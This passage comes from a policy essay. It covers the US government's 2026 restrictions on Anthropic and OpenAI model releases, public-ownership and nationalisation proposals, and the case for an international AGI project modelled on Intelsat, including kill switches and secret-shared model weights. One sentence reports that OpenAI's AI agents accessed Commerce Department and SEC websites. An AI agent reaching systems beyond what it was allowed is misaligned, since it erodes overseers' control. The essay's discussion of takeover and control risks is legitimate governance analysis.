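
The order may nevertheless have encouraged centralisation indirectly. Kahn suggests that investors might doubt whether Anthropic could stay at the frontier if the government kept singling it out. A government that repeatedly blocked one developer could drive it out of the market without planning a merger. In this case the danger seems to have passed, given how much money Anthropic raised in November. AI critic Gary Marcus also warned that the order would persuade Chinese-born researchers at American companies to go home, which would weaken all American developers relative to China's.

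OpenAI soon faced restrictions of its own. Tom's Hardware reports that the US government delayed the release of GPT-5.6 around the end of June. Days later, the White House was still deciding when OpenAI could release its most powerful models widely, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*. Sam Altman said the process wasn't quite "optimal". The delay was temporary, and in November OpenAI released a more advanced model, GPT-6.2.

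An executive order that Trump signed on June 2 asks, but doesn't require, developers to submit advanced models for government review 30 days before release. But a company that saw Anthropic lose its two best models overnight would have good reason to treat the request as an instruction. Bove notes that Anthropic had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily before the dispute ended in what he calls an uneasy truce. He adds that the government's power to switch off Anthropic's models was a risk to the company's plans to sell shares.

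Anthropic wants Congress to replace this informal pressure with a law. It objected to the June order but still argued that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could make it easier to defend keeping several projects in the long term, because officials who could stop a dangerous model would have less need to take over the company that made it. It could also require every developer to meet the same standard, so that careful companies would not lose customers to less careful competitors.

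The order controlled who could use two finished models, but it didn't forbid Anthropic to train a better one. In an intelligence explosion, the most dangerous period could come before a model is released. A government worried about that would want control over training and internal use, which would bring it closer to running the companies itself.

The order also shows how several companies can become less independent without merging. Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it was a private company with other customers. If one official can cut off any developer's best product at a few hours' notice, the next company may be less willing to refuse.

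### Public stakes in AI companies

While Commerce was dealing with Anthropic, politicians were discussing whether the public should own part of the AI companies. Trump said on June 5 that this "would be a beautiful thing" and that his administration would look into it. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, estimates that his administration already holds stakes in about 20 private companies. These include a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel, which the government took in 2025 by converting subsidies into shares.

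Altman had been proposing something similar to the administration since early 2025. Under his plan, every leading American developer would put 5% of its shares into a common fund. The fund would be modelled on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue and pays dividends to residents. The Decoder reports that the talks were still "conceptual" in the summer of 2026 and that the plan could need an act of Congress.

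At mid-2026 valuations, a 5% stake in both OpenAI and Anthropic would have been worth about $91 billion in total, or roughly $270 for each American. If the fund paid out 5% of its value each year, each person would receive about $13 a year. The fund would be worth far more if the companies grew as their investors hope, but at first it would do little to share the wealth from AI.

Even a small stake could affect the government's judgement. Axios points out that the government would have a financial interest in decisions about whether to limit a model's release. If it owned shares only in OpenAI, it might also favour OpenAI over its competitors. Equal stakes in every company would remove that bias, but the fund would still lose money whenever officials slowed the whole industry. Some investors dismissed the offer as a publicity stunt or an attempt to win favour with the administration.

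Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own much more of the leading AI companies. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced on June 18, would impose a one-time tax on AI companies with annual sales above $200 million, payable in shares, giving the government half of each leading company (Roll Call, 2026). His office estimates that the public fund holding these shares would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*). Paying out 5% of that each year would come to $350 billion, or just over $1,000 per person.

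These would be voting shares, and a seven-member commission would use them to block decisions that harmed the public. The president would nominate the members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. Companies with large businesses outside AI would have to split them off, so the bill could turn Google's AI division into a separate company. The bill would therefore keep the number of developers the same or increase it.

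But a commission with half the votes in every leading company could make them all act together. Sanders says Americans must be able to slow AI down, and the commission could do this by blocking faster plans at all of the companies at once. In Gan's race model, three laboratories under a common speed limit are as cautious as a single merged one. The commission would also have much of the power that critics fear in a single project. If courts let the president dismiss its members, as the Supreme Court did for the Federal Trade Commission, control over every leading developer could pass to the White House.

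Neither proposal was close to becoming law when the debate was at its height. Columbia Gorge News found no cosponsors for Sanders's bill just after he introduced it, and Roll Call considered it unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress. The administration was divided over how to use any shares it received. Fortune (2026) reports that Lutnick favoured a national wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children. Semafor reports that officials had dropped an earlier plan for a wealth fund because of concerns about the national debt.

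The table compares these interventions with a merger.

| Form of control | What the government could do | Direct effect on the number of projects | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over release | Delay or withdraw a model | None | Used against Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Part ownership | Share the profits and perhaps vote on decisions | None | Proposed for the leading developers |
| Merger into one project | Direct all frontier development | Reduces it to one | Has not happened |

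### The debate over nationalisation

Critics often call all these measures nationalisation, which obscures their differences. *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* (Competitive Enterprise Institute, 2026) groups Trump's interest in small stakes with Sanders's plan for half of every company. A company that donated 5% of its shares would still choose its own managers, whereas full nationalisation would let the government replace them.

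Supporters of nationalisation argue that AI is too dangerous and important to leave to a few rich people. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares it to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Sanders adds that the public has a claim to the profits because companies built AI from humanity's collective knowledge. These arguments are strongest if the companies would otherwise answer to nobody. The June order weakens that premise because the government could already overrule one of the companies, although it did so in secret and on doubtful authority.

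*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published on Schneier on Security, makes a more conditional case. If investors decided that the two companies would never make enough money, the government could turn them into national laboratories under democratic control. This would preserve useful research that investors would no longer fund. Investors are still willing to fund it, but a crash would make a takeover cheaper and easier to justify.

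Opponents think the government is the greater danger. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and could leave America with a Chinese-style system of social control even if it beat China. In R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer notes that every major technological revolution has produced calls for central control in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to examine such calls carefully, but it is less helpful for judging AI that could take over most research and military work, which no earlier technology could do.

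Both sides fear that a few people will gain too much power, but they disagree about whether company owners or officials would be harder to restrain. Evidence from the previous year supports both concerns. A company's leaders can decide how to build a technology with enormous public consequences, and a government can punish a company that refuses to help it with surveillance.

Even full nationalisation wouldn't have to produce a single project. The United States owns two laboratories that design nuclear weapons, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, and it founded the second in 1952 partly to compete with the first. It could run former AI companies in the same way, so that each had the expertise to check the others' work, though they would all answer to the president.

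Price is another obstacle. The Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes, and investors valued Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. Buying it at that price would cost as much as seven years of the Apollo-sized AI programme that Berg and Ho considered. Merging companies with thousands of employees, existing customers and incompatible systems would also take time, and delay could help China. The government can get much of what it wants from contracts, testing and control over releases at a small fraction of the cost.

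These obstacles make a merger unlikely in ordinary circumstances, but that could change. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* argues that the decision will depend on how both governments perceive the risks and on sudden advances in AI. A major attack carried out with AI, or evidence that one company was about to gain a decisive lead, could persuade officials that controlling releases was no longer enough. In June 2026 they acted within days of learning about a minor flaw, even though the law was unclear. They might act as quickly in a much more serious emergency, when a merger would no longer seem too expensive or disruptive.

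## What the answers imply for an international project

A serious emergency could still lead the US government to merge the country's AI companies. An international AGI project therefore has two main alternatives: a single-state project, most likely American, or continued competition among several regulated companies. The case for an international project is much stronger when the alternative is a single-state project than when it is regulated competition.

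### The four combinations

| | Centralisation is avoidable | Centralisation is unavoidable |
|---|---|---|
| One project would be better than several | Persuade governments and companies to create an international project | Create an international project before one state sets up its own |
| One project would be worse than several | Keep several regulated companies and oppose any project that would replace them | Create an international project to limit the damage |

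If centralisation is unavoidable, both rows favour an international project, so people who disagree about whether centralising is a good idea can still work together on one. Their disagreement matters only if several developers can survive.

A single company could also end up as the only developer at the frontier, but Forethought expects the company's government to step in when the company becomes extremely powerful. The government starts with far more military force and can monitor the company. The result would be a state project, set up in a hurry and without other countries.

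America's allies have the strongest reason to act early, because they can bargain with chips and chip-making equipment before the United States has AGI but might have little to offer afterwards. But if a merger would otherwise happen in 2035, replacing the companies with an international project in 2028 would give up seven years of competition between them.

How good or bad a single project would be depends on who runs it, and the table leaves this out. Someone might think a US-only project would be worse than several companies but a coalition would be better than either, because its members would restrain each other. They would then want an international project in all four cases. Someone else might expect a coalition to be so slow and prone to leaks that even a US-only project would be better. They would then oppose an international project even if centralisation were unavoidable.

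### How the verdict changes with the alternative

In Forethought's January 2026 proposal, the philosopher William MacAskill compares an international project with three alternatives. In his version, a coalition of democracies that includes the United States would govern the project.

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages of an international project |
|---|---|---|
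| US government project | Limits each country's power, is more legitimate, is likelier to share benefits and may have a longer lead | More bureaucracy, and more countries that could leak secrets |
| Regulated private companies | Less racing, and probably better security | More concentrated power and less innovation |
| UN-led project | Easier to achieve, with fewer concessions to authoritarian countries and less risk of deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, and less likely to include China |

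Some features of a coalition project are advantages over one alternative but disadvantages compared with another. A coalition would spread power more widely than a US-only project but concentrate it more than development by several companies would. It would probably be more secure than the companies because governments would help, but less secure than a US-only project because more countries would have access.

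In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) ranks private, national and US-led allied projects on seven properties. The allied project comes first on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostile competition and resistance to misuse. It comes second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Of the other two, the private project ranks above the national one on four of the seven properties, including resistance to misuse. The rankings are Belfield's own judgements and don't show how large the differences are.

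Belfield expects the US government to make the final decisions in an allied project after consulting its partners. The partners could restrain it mainly by withdrawing their money, talent and perhaps chips. This threat is real while the project is still being built, but much weaker after an intelligence explosion has begun, when the project might no longer need them. An allied project's advantage over a US-only one therefore depends on whether the allies have formal powers, such as votes on major decisions, that still work at that stage.

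A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but governments have little reason to create one. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers a treaty that would keep limits on AI until countries had founded a global project. The project could spend more time on safety than companies racing each other can. But it might become more powerful than any of the countries that set it up, which few governments would want. If the treaty required a particular country to join the project before the limits ended, that country could keep them in force by refusing.

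The comparison with private companies depends on how well the government regulates them. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that under the accord the companies signed in September, no public authority receives reports or imposes penalties. OpenAI had confirmed a few days earlier that its AI agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anyone who prefers several regulated companies to an international project is mostly relying on regulation that doesn't exist yet, but the government that has failed to write it would also lead the international project.

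MacAskill tentatively considers an international project the best feasible option, but he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the proposal, according to a footnote in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*. He now thinks it more likely that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone would be fairly modest, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to solve alignment. Both changes make it look better to have several companies developing AGI, because the first to reach it would have less of an advantage over everyone else, and the companies would be less likely to build a dangerous AI.

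### If the first project came to govern the world

Who runs the project matters most if the winner becomes, in effect, a world government. *AGI and World Government*, which MacAskill wrote with Rose Hadshar for Forethought, explains how this could happen without anyone planning it.

Suppose the first project has learned to make AI reliably follow written principles. Someone has to choose those principles, interpret them when they are unclear and decide when to change them. The most obvious arrangement is to give the project's board the final say, which would give it control of the first AGI and its successors. If an intelligence explosion turned AGI into superintelligence before anyone could stop the project, the board could decide what happened to the rest of the world. It might give power back, for example by publishing the model weights, but nobody could force it to.

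On this view, the rules that founders set for an AGI project might in effect become a constitution for the world. Corporate boards were not designed to check that much power, and a chief executive with a loyal AGI could outwit or ignore them. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore prefer a government-led project to a private one, and would rather have several governments lead it than one.

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) illustrate the benefit of having several governments. They suppose that the leader of a democracy has a 20% chance of having authoritarian impulses. If one leader controls the project, there is a 20% chance that the leader will try to make it autocratic. If four leaders would all have to agree, the chance is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%.

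The size of this benefit depends heavily on the voting rule and on whether the leaders' failures are independent. The table varies both for a four-country project. In the third row, a shared cause, such as a war or a worldwide authoritarian movement, has a 5% chance of affecting all four leaders at once, but each leader's total risk is still 20%.

| Conditions | Chance of an attempt with enough support |
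|---|---|
| All four must agree, and their risks are independent | 0.16% |
| Three of the four must agree, and their risks are independent | 2.7% |
| All four must agree, but some of the risk is shared | 5.1% |
| One country can seize the project by force | 20% |

In the first three rows, a coalition is still safer than one government, but once the leaders' risks are linked, the advantage is much smaller than the original model suggests. The last row is the most worrying because if most of the computers are in one country and its soldiers guard them, the other members' votes may count for little.

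One commenter on the essay warned that a single political movement could win power in several member countries, because people often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with their political opponents at home. This commenter wanted a system that could survive as many simultaneous failures as possible. Another doubted that democracy's record was relevant, because no elected leaders have ever had the chance to seize so much power so quickly. The second commenter preferred training AI across many small computers with many owners, but accepted that this might not be possible yet.

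MacAskill and Hadshar also prefer a coalition of democracies to a project that represents everyone. They doubt that the United States would accept a global democracy, and fear that demanding one could lead it to develop AGI alone. They also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. The figure was 31% in the countries most likely to join a coalition.

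Another of their arguments is about moral diversity. A system that represents 100 million people represents 10⁸ times as many people as a single ruler does, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies the number only by about ten. The argument assumes that each tenfold increase is roughly equally valuable. But a coalition of rich democracies would leave out most of the world's poor and most people in some major religious traditions, so the last tenfold increase might add many views that the coalition lacked.

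Countries outside the coalition would have good reason to fear it. They might steal its models, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb its data centres. The essay therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty. It also recommends fixing each member's voting weight, because otherwise a country could gain control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. Over time, though, fixed weights could become very unfair.

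#### Interim rules

MacAskill and Hadshar want the first arrangements to be temporary, since people would design a better system after more thought and with AI's help. The draft treaty in Forethought's proposal would require permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. If an intelligence explosion produced superintelligence one year after AGI, the temporary rules could govern it for four years.

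If the project's old rules stay in force until its members agree on new ones, any country those rules favour has a reason to stall. If the old rules expire first, power may pass to whoever has the computers. For a treaty that limits AI, Finke recommends a five-year term, after which the parties could agree new conditions, extend the treaty by two years or end it. An AGI project is harder to end, because its members can't undo what it has built. The world may also change a great deal before a date set in advance. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a nuclear arms treaty meant to last 15 years, but the Soviet Union collapsed before the treaty was due to end.

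#### How strong the premises are

The essay's argument depends on the project keeping its AI under control, gaining a huge advantage and avoiding interference from other countries. None of this is certain. The project's founders could also limit the board's control over the AI by building in principles that the board couldn't change alone, although this would be risky if those principles turned out to be wrong.

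Creating a coalition also affects the premises. Other countries might be able to stop a US-only project by threatening war or refusing to supply chip-making equipment. MacAskill and Hadshar acknowledge that this would be harder against a coalition, which would have more military power, fewer potential enemies and perhaps the whole chip supply chain. So although a coalition would be less likely than a US-only project to become a dictatorship, it would be more likely to dominate the world.

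Suppose, for illustration, that a US-only project has a 30% chance of dominating the world and, if it does, a 20% chance of becoming autocratic. The chance of a world autocracy is then 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%. If a coalition has a 50% chance of dominating but only a 2.7% chance of then becoming autocratic, the chance of a world autocracy is about 1.4%. On these numbers, the coalition is much better for preventing a world dictatorship. But it is worse for someone who mainly wants to preserve a balance of power, because its chance of dominating is 50% rather than 30%.

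A private company is the least likely of the three to become a world government, because its own state can stop it. This seems to favour companies, but MacAskill and Hadshar say the state would then take over the project itself. Their preference for a government-led project therefore depends partly on centralisation being hard to avoid. They also say they haven't weighed every consideration, including that government leadership might concentrate power further, or make an AI takeover more likely if officials are less competent than the companies.

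### A worked example

The example below uses invented values to show how the chance of centralisation affects the case for promoting an international project. Suppose several regulated companies are worth 70 points, a coalition project 60 and a US-only project 40. Let p be the chance that, without any campaign for an international project, development ends up in a US-only project. The expected value is

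40p + 70(1 − p)

Suppose advocates campaign for an international project and turn 10% of the US-only outcomes into coalitions, gaining 20 points each time. This adds 0.1 × 20 × p = 2p to the expected value.

But the campaign also makes centralisation seem more normal. Where the companies would otherwise have stayed separate, it raises the chance of centralisation from zero to five percentage points. If all this extra centralisation produces coalitions, each case loses 10 points, for an expected loss of 0.05 × 10 × (1 − p) = 0.5(1 − p). The campaign is worthwhile if

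2p > 0.5(1 − p)

2.5p > 0.5

p > 20%

If the extra centralisation produces US-only projects instead, each case loses 30 points, and the condition becomes

2p > 1.5(1 − p)

3.5p > 1.5

p > 43% (approximately)

The second result may be closer to the truth, because a campaign that persuades officials to merge the companies doesn't guarantee that they will invite other countries to help run the merged project. If only a tenth of the extra mergers became coalitions, the campaign would be worthwhile if p were above about 41%.

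The next table shows the lowest value of p at which the campaign pays if one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Extra centralisation is a coalition | Extra centralisation is US-only |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 20% | 43% |
| A coalition is worth 50 instead of 60 | 50% | 60% |
| Several companies are worth 55 instead of 70 | Always pays | 27% |
| The campaign converts 20% of US-only outcomes | 11% | 27% |

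If development by several companies is worth 55, a coalition is better than either alternative, so creating one can't do harm. Weak regulation or a high risk of a reckless race could put the value at 55. If a coalition is worth only 50, it is little better than a US-only project, and campaigning for one is justified only if the chance of centralisation is high.

The events of 2026 suggest that the US government can control frontier models without merging the companies, which is a reason to set p fairly low. But p covers the whole period until AGI, including any future emergency. With the original values and p at 50%, the campaign gains only 0.25 to 0.75 points, because 90% of the US-only outcomes remain US-only.

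### Preparing without committing

MacAskill is more confident that designing a good international project is worthwhile than that anyone should create one. A crisis could suddenly make political leaders want such a project, and they might then adopt whatever plan was available. Working out the details in advance would also expose problems that a slogan such as "CERN for AI" hides, including how to decide who holds the model weights and what happens when members disagree.

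Another Forethought note suggests a less drastic version of the proposal, in which an international project would control only the most dangerous capabilities, especially the ability to do AI research, and companies would remain free to develop helpful ones such as forecasting. This would preserve more competition and might win the companies' support. However, the note's author is unsure whether developers can separate these capabilities. A model that is good at forecasting and programming may also be good at AI research.

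Some measures would help whether there was one project or several. In Forethought's 2024 note, Davidson and Hadshar recommend work on security and on preventing secret loyalties. They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement matters much more than the number of projects, so they would rather improve both arrangements than make a single project more likely.

Many of the safety features that Hastings-Woodhouse designed for a single American project would also suit separate companies. She wants technical staff to report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever a model shows certain dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute grows by a set factor. She found in a 2025 survey of company policies that OpenAI tested its models at every twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic at every fourfold and Google DeepMind at every sixfold. During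 a hundredfold increase, OpenAI would therefore run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. A common rule could close this gap without merging the companies.

She also suggests an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, which American agencies use to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time these reports took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Research on verifying international agreements would also be useful, since a coalition, a treaty between rivals and a joint slowdown would all need verification.

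Belfield would build an allied project in stages. Governments would first agree on a pilot, run it, and invest more only if it worked. They would bring in the remaining projects later and then seek agreements with adversaries. Working in stages would leave time to abandon the plan, but the early stages wouldn't reduce racing, because the pilot would be an additional competitor until the remaining projects joined.

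Countries are already cooperating on AI in less ambitious ways. In October 2026 the United States and 16 other countries endorsed an initiative to use advanced AI in science and give researchers more access to computing, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The initiative could build useful working relationships between governments, but sharing computers for research is very different from sharing control over AGI.

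### A convention before the intelligence explosion

Governments could also agree in advance on when to make the decision. MacAskill's *A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, written for Forethought, proposes that the United States promise to pause frontier AI development for one month when AI reaches a certain threshold, and host a convention during that month to draft treaties.

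A panel of experts would decide when AI had crossed the threshold, using AI tests, investment figures and economic data as guides. The right moment would be late enough for politicians to see that an intelligence explosion was close and for AI to help with the negotiations. It would also have to be early enough that AI takeover wasn't yet a serious danger and no country was much more powerful than the rest.

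Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused their own frontier development and didn't steal models. The United States would probably still make the final decisions. MacAskill compares this with the founding of the United Nations, when countries that had joined the alliance against the Axis powers could become members but the United States wrote almost all of the charter. The treaties could cover further AI development, new weapons, resources in space, the rights of digital beings and how to preserve democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Negotiators could extend the pause if they needed more time.

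The convention wouldn't have to settle in advance how many projects there should be. It could create an international project, set limits for several companies or do neither. Its members would know more by then about how fast AI was improving and whether one developer was pulling ahead.

A country with a long lead could pause for a month and still be ahead. If China were eight months behind and kept working, a one-month pause would cut the American lead to seven months. But a company with a one-month lead over its American competitors would lose it unless they all paused too. The government would need the power to halt training, which it didn't use when it blocked two finished models in June 2026.

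The strongest reason to doubt the plan is that the United States could ignore the treaties once it was far ahead. MacAskill replies that it might keep its promises anyway, which relies on goodwill, and that the treaties could be enforced, for example by moving further AI development into an international project. Such enforcement could work only if the project was ready before the American lead became overwhelming, which is another reason to design it early.

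The pause could also come at the wrong time. If the explosion took only days or weeks, it might be nearly over before delegates arrived. MacAskill thinks such a fast explosion is very unlikely, and suggests scheduling the pause to begin automatically. If progress were gradual, ordinary politics might be enough. A commenter on the proposal worried that governments waiting for the threshold would ignore dangers that built up slowly, or that the panel would announce an explosion that never came.

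MacAskill considers immediate regulation the best alternative to the convention. It wouldn't benefit from later evidence or AI advice, but governments would have rules in place if the convention failed. Governments could do both. Countries often do most of the work on a new constitution before the convention that adopts it, and a fixed event could give officials and researchers a reason to start drafting now.

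### Whether preparing makes centralisation likelier

Preparing a plan for an international project could make a merger of the companies more likely. An official who wanted a merger might be put off by the difficulty of designing the new project, and a detailed plan would remove some of that difficulty. The government could also adopt the parts of the plan that ban competing training runs and leave out the parts that give other countries power.

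Making political leaders more aware that an intelligence explosion could happen soon has a similar effect. MacAskill suggests doing this because leaders would then be more willing to accept an international project, but the same belief could persuade an American president to take over AGI development and share it with nobody. Raising awareness would help most if allied governments understood the danger at least as early as the US government did and had already agreed what they would ask for.

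On the other hand, a government that wants control badly enough won't wait for a good plan. In that case, the lack of one would mostly make the result worse. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, but the worked example shows what would have to be true. Suppose quiet design work converts only 5% of US-only outcomes into coalitions, half as many as the campaign, but causes US-only centralisation in just 1% of the cases where the companies would otherwise have stayed separate. It is then worthwhile if

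0.05 × 20 × p > 0.01 × 30 × (1 − p)

which holds when p is above about 23%, compared with 43% for the campaign. The design work has a lower threshold even though it changes fewer outcomes, because its side effects shrink by more than its benefits.

Designers can reduce the side effects further by making their plans hard to adopt only in part. A treaty could delay the ban on competing training runs until the allies have received their votes and the means to shut down the data centres. Designers could also publish a plan for regulating several companies alongside the treaty, so that officials in a crisis would have a ready alternative to a merger.

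## Intelsat for AGI: a US-led coalition with limited votes for allies

MacAskill's Intelsat for AGI would give America's allies a vote on a short list of major decisions and leave the rest to the United States. Forethought hopes this would bring most of the benefits of an international project while being easier for the United States to accept and less likely to be slowed by bureaucracy. The original Intelsat, which built the first global satellite communications network, began with a similar division of power.

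### How Intelsat began

In April 1961 the Soviet Union put the first person in space. Two days later President Kennedy asked his aides how the United States could win the space race, and one of their answers was a global satellite system. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025) explains that the United States was already ahead in communications satellites. The government also wanted to win over developing countries, and a shared network would do that better than one the Americans imposed.

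Without the government, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built and owned the network. AT&T was working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served rich countries. The government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the Earth and work with simpler ground stations. The simpler stations suited developing countries and the American armed forces, which wanted stations they could move. An international project let the government choose the technology, and MacAskill and Hadshar think the founders of an AGI project could likewise steer it towards safer kinds of AI.

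In 1962 Congress created the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company whose 15 directors included three chosen by the president. COMSAT managed Intelsat for its first 15 years and hired other companies to build the satellites. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed the founding agreement in August 1964. They could move this fast because the group was small, the Europeans negotiated as a bloc, and everyone agreed to settle the permanent rules later.

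Each member had a quota, based on its expected use of the system, that set its share of both the costs and the votes. The annex to the *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the United States 61%, Britain 8.4%, and France and West Germany 6.1% each. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1%, probably by mistake. Later members could take up to 17% of the quotas, with everyone else's shrinking in proportion, so the American share could fall to 50.6% (61 × 0.83). A starting share of 60.1% could have fallen just below half, so it would not have guaranteed the United States a majority.

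The United States could decide routine matters alone. But for 14 kinds of decision, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, it needed at least 12.5 votes from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so the United States needed some European support. If members still disagreed after 60 days about certain budgets, contracts, launches or the first global satellites, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5, exactly what those three countries had. Europe could therefore delay these decisions but couldn't block them forever. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

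Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, about two years later than its founding agreement had planned but in time to broadcast the moon landing. That was still quick for a new organisation using a new technology.

### How the United States lost its majority

The Europeans accepted American control partly because it was temporary. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so Europe could get better terms later. The founding agreement set a target of January 1970 for permanent rules but stayed in force until those rules were ready. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. The permanent rules took effect in February 1973, three years late, and COMSAT didn't fully hand over management until 1979.

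The new rules, set out in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), based votes on actual use and capped any one governor's share at 40%, dividing the excess equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes, or all governors but three, however few votes they held. If the United States had 40%, it could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second. On a board of 20, for example, 17 governors could overrule the United States and two allies.

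Intelsat's monopoly weakened too. The interim rules hadn't allowed separate regional systems, but under the permanent rules Intelsat's assembly could only make recommendations about them. Most of the serious competition came from Intelsat's own members, which set up domestic systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and from fibre-optic cables, which took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, began in 1971 but stayed small.

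The end of the Cold War greatly reduced American interest in keeping Intelsat as it was. In 2000 Congress passed a law calling for full privatisation, according to the GAO audit *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004). A note in the U.S. Code records that Intelsat transferred its assets to a private successor on 18 July 2001. In 2025 another satellite company, SES, completed its purchase of Intelsat, a deal that Space Intel Report attributes to competition from Starlink.

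### Where satellites and AGI differ

For AGI, the most worrying difference is that the American lead may grow. A promise to renegotiate was valuable to Europe in 1964 because Europe expected to catch up, so it could wait for stronger rights. If an intelligence explosion made the American lead much larger, the allies would have less bargaining power when they negotiated permanent rules, so they would need strong rights from the start.

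But the allies have more leverage now than they did in the 1960s. European governments considered threatening to build a rival satellite system then, but realised that they lacked the technology. Today the United States depends on allies for AI chips, above all on ASML, the Dutch company that makes essential chip-making machines, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips. Forethought thinks this makes a joint project more attractive to the United States but could slow the negotiations, because allies may hold out for better terms.

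The United States needed little persuading to share satellites, and committed itself to an international system before consulting other countries or working out how the system would run. Intelsat shows that a leading country may choose to share a valuable technology when sharing serves its aims, but it provides little evidence about whether allies could force that country to share. Some negotiation was also unavoidable because foreign countries had to build ground stations or let Americans build them. An American AI company can sell its services over the internet without similar cooperation.

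Allies might accept a small share of AGI's economic benefits because the total could be vastly larger than for satellite communications. Forethought puts the satellite communications market at about $23 billion and the AI market at over $600 billion, even before AGI. But AGI's military importance is also much greater. Armed forces set up their own satellite systems, which left Intelsat to run a mainly commercial one. A single AGI system could help design drugs, plan a war and hack foreign computers, so sharing it for civilian purposes could also mean sharing military capabilities.

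Intelsat's members had free access to its technical information. One reader of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* thought that keeping AGI from spreading through a multinational project would be hard or impossible, which might be enough to make the project a bad idea. The reply was that a project could limit its membership, require strong security and share only encrypted pieces of its models. Some spread might also be good because it would make power less concentrated. Member countries would have less reason to build their own frontier models, which they might then publish.

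### What MacAskill proposes

In Forethought's plan, a few democracies would form a coalition and then negotiate with the United States. Five of the nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence through the Five Eyes arrangement. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are important to the chip industry.

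Taiwan matters even more to that industry, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely. It could join later under the name Chinese Taipei, as it did at the World Trade Organization, and might get shares at a reduced price in return for providing chip factories. China could also join later, since MacAskill assumes the United States would reject it as a founder.

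The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop AGI. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, to get well ahead of competitors. On current trends, MacAskill expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he thinks governments should start soon, before outspending everyone becomes too expensive to be politically possible. Governments could also promise to buy huge numbers of chips, and could clear the way for new power plants.

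This would make AGI arrive sooner, but MacAskill would accept that in exchange for more control over when development stops and starts. As with an American merger, the extra time would come after human-level AI instead of before it.

Member countries would need the project's approval for any training run outside the project that used more than 10²⁷ calculations. If the computation used in the largest runs grew fourfold each year, as Berg and Ho assumed, those runs would have passed this limit in early 2026, so the rule would already apply to frontier developers. Members could buy advanced AI chips and would share the project's profits in proportion to their investment.

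Non-member countries would still benefit if they were "in good standing", meaning they hadn't attacked members or trained models above the limit without permission. They could buy access to some models and trade in AI-developed products. Members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty, and to give them a fair share of newly valuable resources. Countries not in good standing would get none of this, and members would cut them out of all AI-related trade.

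Countries in good standing would also receive 10% of the project's shares, half divided equally among countries and half according to population. If the project paid out $1 trillion a year and about 185 outside countries, with 7.4 billion people, qualified, each country would get about $270 million, plus nearly $7 per inhabitant. India would receive about $10 billion, or $7 per person, and Iceland about $273 million, or nearly $700 per person. The payments would matter more to small countries than to large ones, which are the most able to build a rival project.

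To stop the United States from taking over, the plan puts half the data centres in other founding countries and gives the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches. Each founder would also hold a piece of the encrypted model weights, and decrypting them would require agreement from six of the nine.

MacAskill suggests a method such as Shamir's secret sharing for this. In one version, a computer encrypts the weights with a secret number k, the key, and hides k in a formula with five other random numbers:

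f(x) = k + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

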